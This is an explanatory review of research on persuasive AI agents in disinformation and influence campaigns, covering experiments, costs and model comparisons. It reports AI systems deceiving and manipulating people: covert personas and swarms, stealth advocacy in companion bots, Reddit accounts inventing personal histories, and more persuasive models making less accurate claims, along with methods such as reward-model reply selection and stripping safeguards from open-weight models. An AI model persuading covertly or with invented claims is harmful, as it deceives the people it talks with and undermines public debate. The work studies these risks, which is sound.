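# Persuasive AI agents in disinformation and targeted influence campaigns: evidence, detection and regulation

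## What are persuasive AI agents and influence campaigns?

A persuasive agent is an AI system that converses with people and that someone has instructed or trained to change what they believe or do. A political party might run one openly on its website. An intelligence service might run thousands on social media under invented names. The second use would be an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Such operations long predate AI agents, and research on them grew quickly after Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. Language models have since raised the question of how much changes when propagandists no longer need people to converse with their targets.

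### How an operator shapes an agent

Today's conversational agents run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so it can answer an objection or use a detail about the user's job from ten messages earlier.

The easiest way for an operator, whoever puts the agent in front of the public, to steer it is through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the user normally never sees. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran one model, Gemini 3 Pro, under two such prompts, each about a page of plain English. Both gave the model a covert goal, but one told it to use particular manipulative techniques and the other told it not to invent facts or deceive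 anyone.

Post-training sets how a model behaves by default. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further on example replies and on people's ratings of replies. Rewarding replies for shifting opinion would make the model better at shifting opinion. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* roughly estimates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report what they think. A model can also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. The essay warns that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. For this reason, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion without requiring intent. The term "persuasive agent" is narrower and covers only systems that somebody has directed toward a goal.

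An operator also chooses between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Even so, an operator may not need an open-weight model. As Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, many firms that sell influence campaigns are also ordinary marketing companies, and a model provider will probably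 give them an account.

### Persuasion, manipulation and three hard cases

Misinformation is false or misleading information, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation need not contain either. Goldstein and colleagues define it by its covert or deceptive method, whether or not the message is true. For example, a government that pays people to pose as locals and post accurate complaints about a rival's corruption is running an influence operation.

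The line between persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw. In ordinary usage, persuasion works by argument and evidence, while manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws roughly this contrast, between offering reasons a person can consciously evaluate and using influence that obscures its own intentions or exploits weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues instead treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and call the benign kind "rational persuasion". Philosophers have not settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. For instance, if manipulation is hidden influence, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because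 they are obvious to the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the distinction contentious in practice.

A drinks manufacturer might pay for an agent that argues against a sugar tax with accurate claims and sound reasoning but never mentions who is paying. Akbulut and colleagues would not count this as rational persuasion, which they say requires transparent goals, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats the pursuit of an undisclosed objective as the critical mark of manipulation. Someone who defines manipulation as trickery would hesitate to call it that, because a person who accepts a sound argument for its soundness has not acquired a bad reason. The best answer is probably that the concealment is manipulative to the extent that it wins trust that naming the sponsor would have lost. If the effort is an organised attempt to sway the vote, it is an influence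 operation under any of these theories.

Whether a selective but accurate list of facts is manipulative depends on what the listener takes the speaker to be doing. Voters don't expect a party's own chatbot to make the other side's case, and they can discount what it says. If the same list comes from an assistant they consult as a neutral adviser, it exploits their false belief that the assistant is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even purely informational influence can be manipulative in its choice of what to present, and that exaggeration probably works best on someone who expects objective advice. Finding no errors in an agent's statements therefore doesn't show whether it manipulated anyone.

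*A false personal story told for a good cause.* An agent urging vaccination describes losing a brother to measles. It had no brother, so this is deception and hence manipulation. Whether it is also wrong is a separate question, and few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case or wrong only when it harms its target. A common position is that the deceit always counts against the act but that enough good can outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues have a useful pair of terms for this. The story does "process harm", because it subverts the listener's reasoning, but it does "outcome harm" only if the listener changes belief or behaviour and is worse off for it. (Legal tests can be narrower still; the EU's turns on significant harm.)

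### The chain from contact to behaviour

To change what people do, a campaign has to complete five steps:

1. reach a person;
2. hold a conversation with them;
3. have them accept the argument;
4. have the change last;
5. have it alter what they do.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies an older idea from the political scientist John Zaller, that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and objects that most research on AI persuasion starts at acceptance. Campaigns lose people at each step, and these losses compound. When the team advertised a paid chat with a political chatbot on Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. If those conversations left support 5 percentage points higher a month later, as in the team's survey experiment, the net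 gain would be about four supporters, who might not vote any differently.

Laboratory persuasiveness concerns the middle of the chain, and real-world reach concerns its beginning. Harm is a separate question, because a campaign can complete all five steps and leave people better informed, or do damage without completing them. Goldstein and colleagues describe operations that don't need to convince anyone of a particular claim. Some aim only to distract people from an awkward story, and others wear down trust in everything people read.

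### Three routes to an audience

Covert personas on social platforms are the most familiar route. Before language models, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and messaged members of both communities directly. AI could run many such accounts at once. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe swarms of AI-run personas with lasting identities and memories, which coordinate with one another, vary their tone and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. A swarm could also influence readers without talking to them, by creating a synthetic consensus in which dozens of apparently unconnected people agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what their peers seem to think influences people more than evidence does. They present the resulting harms to democracy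 as conditional projections.

Declared campaign bots are a form of overt persuasion in which the agent identifies itself as an AI and argues for a candidate or policy. They raise the fewest ethical difficulties but have the most trouble with the first two steps, because people have to choose to talk politics with a machine.

Users already talk to general assistants and companions, often daily and about personal matters. Whoever steers one can attempt stealth persuasion, which is undisclosed advocacy slipped into conversations about other things. Burtell and Woodside imagine a romantic companion bot that asks its user about last night's political debate and then casts doubt on one candidate's competence. The developer can steer a model through post-training, and the operator can steer it through the system prompt. Outsiders who control neither can still influence the model by planting material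 in the sources it learns from. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of clumsy websites with little human traffic. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that gathers text for language models.

### What conversation, low cost and scale add

Leaflets, television spots and bots' canned posts are static messages that don't change in response to what people think of them. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute, the technologist Louis Rosenberg compares a conversational agent to a salesperson, who probes, meets resistance and adjusts rather than handing over a document with a fixed set of arguments. Door-to-door canvassers have always done this for campaigns, but they can only visit a few dozen homes at a time.

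Goldstein and colleagues compare the costs of human-written and machine-written posts. If a person earns an hourly wage *w* and can write *H* posts an hour, each post costs *w/H*. For machine-written posts, suppose a person on the same wage can review *R* drafts an hour and each draft costs *c* in computing. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, each usable post costs (*c* + *w/R*)/*p*. When *c* is negligible, the machine is cheaper if *R/H* > 1/*p*. For example, if one draft in five is usable, the propagandist saves money when a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Live conversation leaves little time for human review, so an operator who trusts the model to reply unreviewed saves nearly all the labour. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents in computing per conversation.

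These savings could matter even if an agent argued no better than a person. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that personal interaction time has been the scarce resource in persuasion. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertising does, but no campaign can provide that kind of contact to every voter. Even an agent of average eloquence would give propagandists a new capability if it could spend an hour a week with each of a million people. Burtell and Woodside add that when campaigns can buy persuasion as a service, money may replace the volunteers they once had to win over first.

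The argument from scale is strongest for agents that people already use and trust, and weaker for strangers who turn up in the replies. The same essay that makes the argument about time also expects people to resist short approaches from strangers, because easily manipulated ancestors would have fared badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that exposure to competing views may weaken the influence of any single source. The Internet Research Agency posted heavily on Twitter in 2016, yet 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

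### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most of the evidence on persuasive agents comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants either to talk with an agent or to join a control group that does something else. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the difference between them afterwards estimates the conversation's effect.

In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video (the control group), watched a teacher argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or discussed the subject with a chatbot. On a five-point agreement scale averaged over three questions, the chatbot groups ended 0.363 points above the control group. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants, was 0.027. The 95% confidence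 interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.31 to 0.42. Intervals built this way capture the true effect about 95 times in 100. An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no effect. The interval does not account for whether paid survey-takers resemble voters.

In the same experiment, the share of people supporting the tuition policy was about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group immediately afterwards and about 5 points higher a month later. A 13-point difference could be 53% support against 40%, for example. These are net figures, so some people may have moved the other way. Other studies use "percentage points" for movement on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, where a 5-point effect could mean that everyone agreed slightly more or that a few people changed sides, so the two kinds of figure cannot be compared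 directly.

Some papers report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. This helps readers compare studies that use different scales, though the same 5 points will look larger in a group whose members already mostly agree.

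Estimates of how persuasive an AI is depend on what the control group saw and which outcome was measured. Chen and colleagues showed their control group something irrelevant, so their estimate is the whole effect of the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already favoured one side, so their estimate is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which one would expect to be smaller. Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour separately from belief, asking participants for a commitment in principle and then for one involving money. Some evaluations only ask raters how persuasive a message seems, and Chen and colleagues cite research finding that such ratings rarely track actual changes of mind.

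## Are AI agents more persuasive than people and political advertisements?

In typed conversations with paid participants, the best AI models now shift opinions more than campaign videos do. They also shift opinions about 4 to 6 points more, on a 100-point agreement scale, than champion debaters and professional canvassers using the same chat window. This lead over the human experts disappeared when researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

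### Candidates in three elections

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots can change how people feel about candidates. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

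More than 2,300 Americans took part, about two months before the election. When the chatbots talked about policy, the pro-Harris one moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Donald Trump, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Lin, in *Governing AI Persuasion*, puts the Canadian result in terms of votes: 1 in 11 people who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched to him, and 1 in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to his. (These were answers to a survey question, not ballots.)

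Similar experiments produced effects ranging from under 2 points to about 10, probably in part because some people's views were more settled than others. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024. Vargiu and Nai report double-digit effects for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few voters have old loyalties.

Lin and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments on advertising rather than showing ads to their own participants. Waldron's figure that the pro-Harris chatbot was roughly four times as effective as ads from the 2016 and 2020 elections comes from this comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that such comparisons are weak because the people and settings differ between studies. Estimates of advertising's effect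 also differ. Lin says television and digital ads typically shift preferences by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, while Vargiu and Nai put the effect on vote choice below 1 point. The pro-Trump chatbot's effect of 1.51 points is within the first range and above the second, though neither estimate uses quite the same scale as the chatbot result.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le tested chatbots and a video in the same experiment. Over two rounds, they tested seven models on 19,145 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The first round, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. On immigration, people watched either an unrelated video or a 43-second video in favour of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or chatted with one of four models that argued the same case. On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against raising it to $15 an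 hour. The table shows the percentage-point difference from the control group in the share of people who took the side being argued.

| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| All four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 (carried over) |

Only the immigration column is a direct comparison. Because of a technical fault, participants assigned to the minimum-wage video saw a blank page. The researchers moved them into the control group and used the ad's effect from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which was 9.7 points. They then reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones on ten measured traits, which reduced the estimate to 5.9 points. The chatbots lead by 7.7 points on the adjusted estimate and by 3.9 on the raw one, so about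 half of the 7.7-point lead comes from the adjustment, which can't correct for unmeasured traits.

The 2025 study had found no advantage for the chatbot. In its first experiment, the teacher's three-minute video moved people 0.349 points on the five-point scale and the chatbot, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved them 0.363, a difference well within chance. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three issues, and the ads were slightly more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le credit the change since then to more capable models. They may well be right, but the prompts and the amount the chatbot wrote also changed. The 2025 study's prompts drew on training materials for canvassers and told the chatbot to listen and build rapport. In that study's typical conversation the chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words, compared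 with 614 in August 2025, and the experiments with human persuaders show that the amount an AI writes matters a great deal.

The gaps between models are smaller than the gap between any of them and the immigration video. In August, Claude beat Grok by 3.6 points on immigration, only about twice the statistical uncertainty in that difference. The differences were clearer in the second round, in November 2025, which had 6,157 participants. Some were in a control group, and the rest were paired with chatbots that argued against their existing view. Across both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share taking its side by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. On the minimum wage alone, Claude led Grok by 6 points, with a standard error of 1.4 on each estimate. GPT-5 did as well as Claude when the chatbots argued against the two policies. This round had no video, so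 nobody has compared these newer models directly with advertisements.

### Chatbots against people

In early comparisons, AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools studies that directly compared machine-written and human-written persuasion, and finds an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

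The people in such comparisons often had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid a bonus for persuading successfully. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions for money while Claude or a human persuader argued in a chat window for an answer the researchers had chosen. Quiz takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions, but the human persuaders did not.

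Most of those human persuaders had no particular skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who did. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and then rated it again. The platform randomly matched each participant with an AI or a live human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

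The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary Prolific workers. To find more persuasive people, the team held a four-round knockout tournament with 1,154 participants over three weeks and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and everyone else had to use the positions they chose. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The top four persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

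| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points, 0–100 scale) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice chats | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

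The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 13 points. The leads in the table are relative to that overall average, except for the coached debaters, whom the team compared with the AIs in the same experiment. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AIs in that experiment by 6.0 points.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions meant to close the gap, using a tool built around the AI that had outperformed them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more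 persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that any individual was as persuasive as the AI. The highest individual estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. Their method pulls each person's noisy score towards the group average. Without that correction, 3 of 318 individual estimates were nominally above the AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if the people had been as persuasive as the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

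### Making the AI write like a person

The AI had the advantage of speed and length in these chats. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the second experiment, which included the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to about 50 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

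So, message for message, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion debater. It needed more messages to match the debaters, averaging 6.4 exchanges per conversation to their 4.7. The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. It may also underestimate how persuasive an AI can be in short messages. The researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information, which suits long replies, and the length limit cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. An AI with instructions suited to short messages might do better.

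The full-speed result is the better guide to a party's declared chatbot, which can send long messages instantly. A covert persona posing as a fellow voter in a messaging app would probably perform more like the slowed-down version, because sending 294 words in under a second would reveal that it was a machine. Even so, an operator could run thousands of these conversations at once, each with an agent about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

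### Donations, petitions and other actions

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to the charity Save the Children. Participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, a neutral chatbot or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence.

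The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers is uncertain, because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence between them and the AI is well established. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, argues that the result is oversold because canvassers were competing over fractions of a pound. This objection is fair. The participants were also giving away a bonus they had only just received, whereas a street canvasser usually asks for a monthly payment from someone's bank account.

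*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured petition signing but did not compare AI with human persuaders. In experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models urged participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants counted as signers only if they opened a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

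The first experiment also measured other ways of helping the organisation behind the petition. Participants donated 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to it than the control group did, about 8 pence. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised when offered a chance to switch it to another charity. In a task where each click earned the organisation 3 pence, up to 100 clicks, they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

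Did the conversations that changed minds most also produce the most signatures? They did not. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second it was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but with so few data points the true correlation could still be moderate. (A rough calculation for the 15 combinations gives an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5.)

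Two other results make it more plausible that changing attitudes and getting people to act are separate effects. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes also changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues connect this to the old political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. An agent could therefore help a campaign while barely changing anyone's opinion, and the model that changes attitudes most, which was Claude in Chen, Kalla and Le's ranking, may not be the best at getting people to act.

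### What beating experts establishes

The expert experiments are good evidence for the fairly narrow claim that a leading AI model changes stated opinions more than very capable people do in typed conversations between strangers about a policy chosen in advance. The human persuaders received money, time and the choice of topics, but the AI still led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups examined.

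The human persuaders were tested only in typed chats with strangers, which may understate how persuasive people can be. Professional canvassers did no better than the gifted amateurs who won the tournament, but canvassers learn their trade in person, where they can read a face, and little of that helps in a text chat. The interface may also have slowed people down. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste in prepared answers. Speech or video might also narrow the gap between people and AI, though the researchers cite recent studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages. A friend or family doctor might do far better than a debating champion, but no one has tested the AI against them.

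All of these studies also paid people for their attention, so a participant on Prolific will spend 14 minutes on a policy argument because that is the job. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single overt chat moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, while undisclosed advocacy spread through ordinary use of an assistant had very little effect.

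Differences in attention are also the main weakness of the comparison with advertisements. The immigration video lasted 43 seconds, while the chats could last up to 500 seconds. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference in persuasion, since the three-minute video in the 2025 study raised support for the same policy by about 13 points, no more than the 43-second video did later. But comparing one ad with one conversation leaves out reach. A campaign can show a short video several times to millions of people who never asked for it, whereas people have to stop and type to use a chatbot.

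Nearly all of these figures also measure opinions only minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants also heard no one argue the opposing side, whereas in an election the same voter would hear from that side, which can use the same models.

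A little evidence comes from outside paid surveys. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users. That is a striking result for an older model with unpaid readers, but those readers had asked for counterarguments, and some accounts invented personal histories, including one that posed as a rape victim.

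Even so, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, mainly because its visible influence on the world seems so small. Tadepalli similarly finds that the effects of these models are hard to find, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use them. Much of the disagreement with the experiments is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and creating movements, and no experiment described here tests an AI at any of those. The experiments are better evidence of how persuasive an agent is once a conversation has started, because even an agent that argues well will have no visible influence if nobody talks to it.

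## What makes an AI agent persuasive, and do tailoring and falsehood help?

AI agents seem to persuade mainly by giving people many relevant factual claims, accurate or not. Training and instructions that produce more claims usually make an agent more persuasive and often less accurate. Telling the agent about the person it is talking to adds little. An agent doesn't need falsehoods to persuade, but a model that is free to lie can talk undecided people into a conspiracy theory about as well as out of one.

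### What changes an agent's persuasiveness, and by how much

Much of this evidence comes from one study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 models that argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns with the same pay.

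The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table shows how many points each change added on the 100-point scale. For comparison, the average condition moved people 9.4 points.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
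| A second model choosing the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Training open-weight models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

Smaller studies had not found that conversation was more persuasive than static messages, but this study found that it was for both models tested, by 3.6 points for GPT-4.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4o. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

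Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Training compute varied more than 10,000-fold across the study's open-weight and commercial models, and each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion. But the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger.

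Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o is the most informative, because they are probably the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a gain that would take about 160 times as much computing on the study's fitted line. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which part of the new post-training was responsible, or whether OpenAI noticed that the model had become more persuasive. A developer could therefore release a considerably more persuasive model as an ordinary update.

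### Training a model to pick persuasive replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment and found no detectable effect on persuasion.

The method that worked used a reward model, a second model trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's attitude. At each turn, the agent drafted several replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The agent itself therefore did not have to get better at arguing.

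Using a reward model to choose replies helped open-weight models more than commercial ones. The researchers suggest this is because commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. According to the study's preprint, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

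If a small open-weight model can match a large commercial one, the safeguards on commercial models protect less, because an operator can run the small one beyond its developer's control. But the experiment doesn't quite show that anyone can have such an agent, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. That many ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000 at the $20 hourly rate assumed in *Risks from AI persuasion*. This is a lot for a lone activist but very little for a government or a national party.

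Another experiment found almost the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, some written by versions of the same small Llama model. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made the model's texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, did not make them any more persuasive.

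The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The French team first trained its model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then measured the gain from that starting point. No group read texts from the original model, so some of the gain may have come from repairing damage done by the conspiracy training. Participants also read fixed texts, whereas the reward model in the *Science* study chose replies to suit the conversation so far. Both studies find that some kind of persuasion training can improve a small model, but neither shows which kind an operator would need.

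### The case for information

In each conversation, the *Science* study's models also followed one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others named a strategy from research on persuasion, such as storytelling, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (drawing out people's experiences and listening without judging). The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing scored below 8.3.

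To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77 and about 0.3 points of attitude change for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. The reward model's behavior is consistent with this pattern, since the replies it selected for open-weight models contained more factual claims even though it had no instruction to prefer them.

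This doesn't prove that the claims themselves change minds, because an instruction to use evidence also changes a reply's length, tone and apparent expertise. The correlation of 0.77 is also based on only eight instructions, and the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99. An experiment by Lin and colleagues provides better evidence. When they barred their election chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive effect, as PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise attribute the AI's lead over champion debaters to supplying more information faster, since the lead disappeared when the AI was held to human speed and length.

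Extra claims probably have diminishing returns. The slowed-down AI in the debater experiments made about 25 fewer claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced its lead about twice as much as it did. The comparison is rough because the AI also replied more slowly.

Chen, Kalla and Le found that instructions to use information made some of the newer models they tested more persuasive and others less. The effect had already varied by model in the *Science* study, where the instruction helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than the older GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4o made fewer than 10 checkable claims per conversation without the instruction and more than 25 with it, so it had a lot of room to add claims. A model that already argues from evidence may have little to gain and may just become tedious, although nobody has confirmed that explanation. An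 operator would have to test an instruction on the model it plans to use.

Deep canvassing may also have failed more because an AI was doing it than because of the technique itself. When a stranger on the doorstep listens patiently, the resident may feel that someone has made an effort for them. People know that being patient takes a chatbot no effort.

### Why the more persuasive agents were less accurate

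Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate, but several of the changes that increased persuasion reduced that share:

- Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information lowered it from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
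- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, had a share of accurate claims about 13 percentage points lower.
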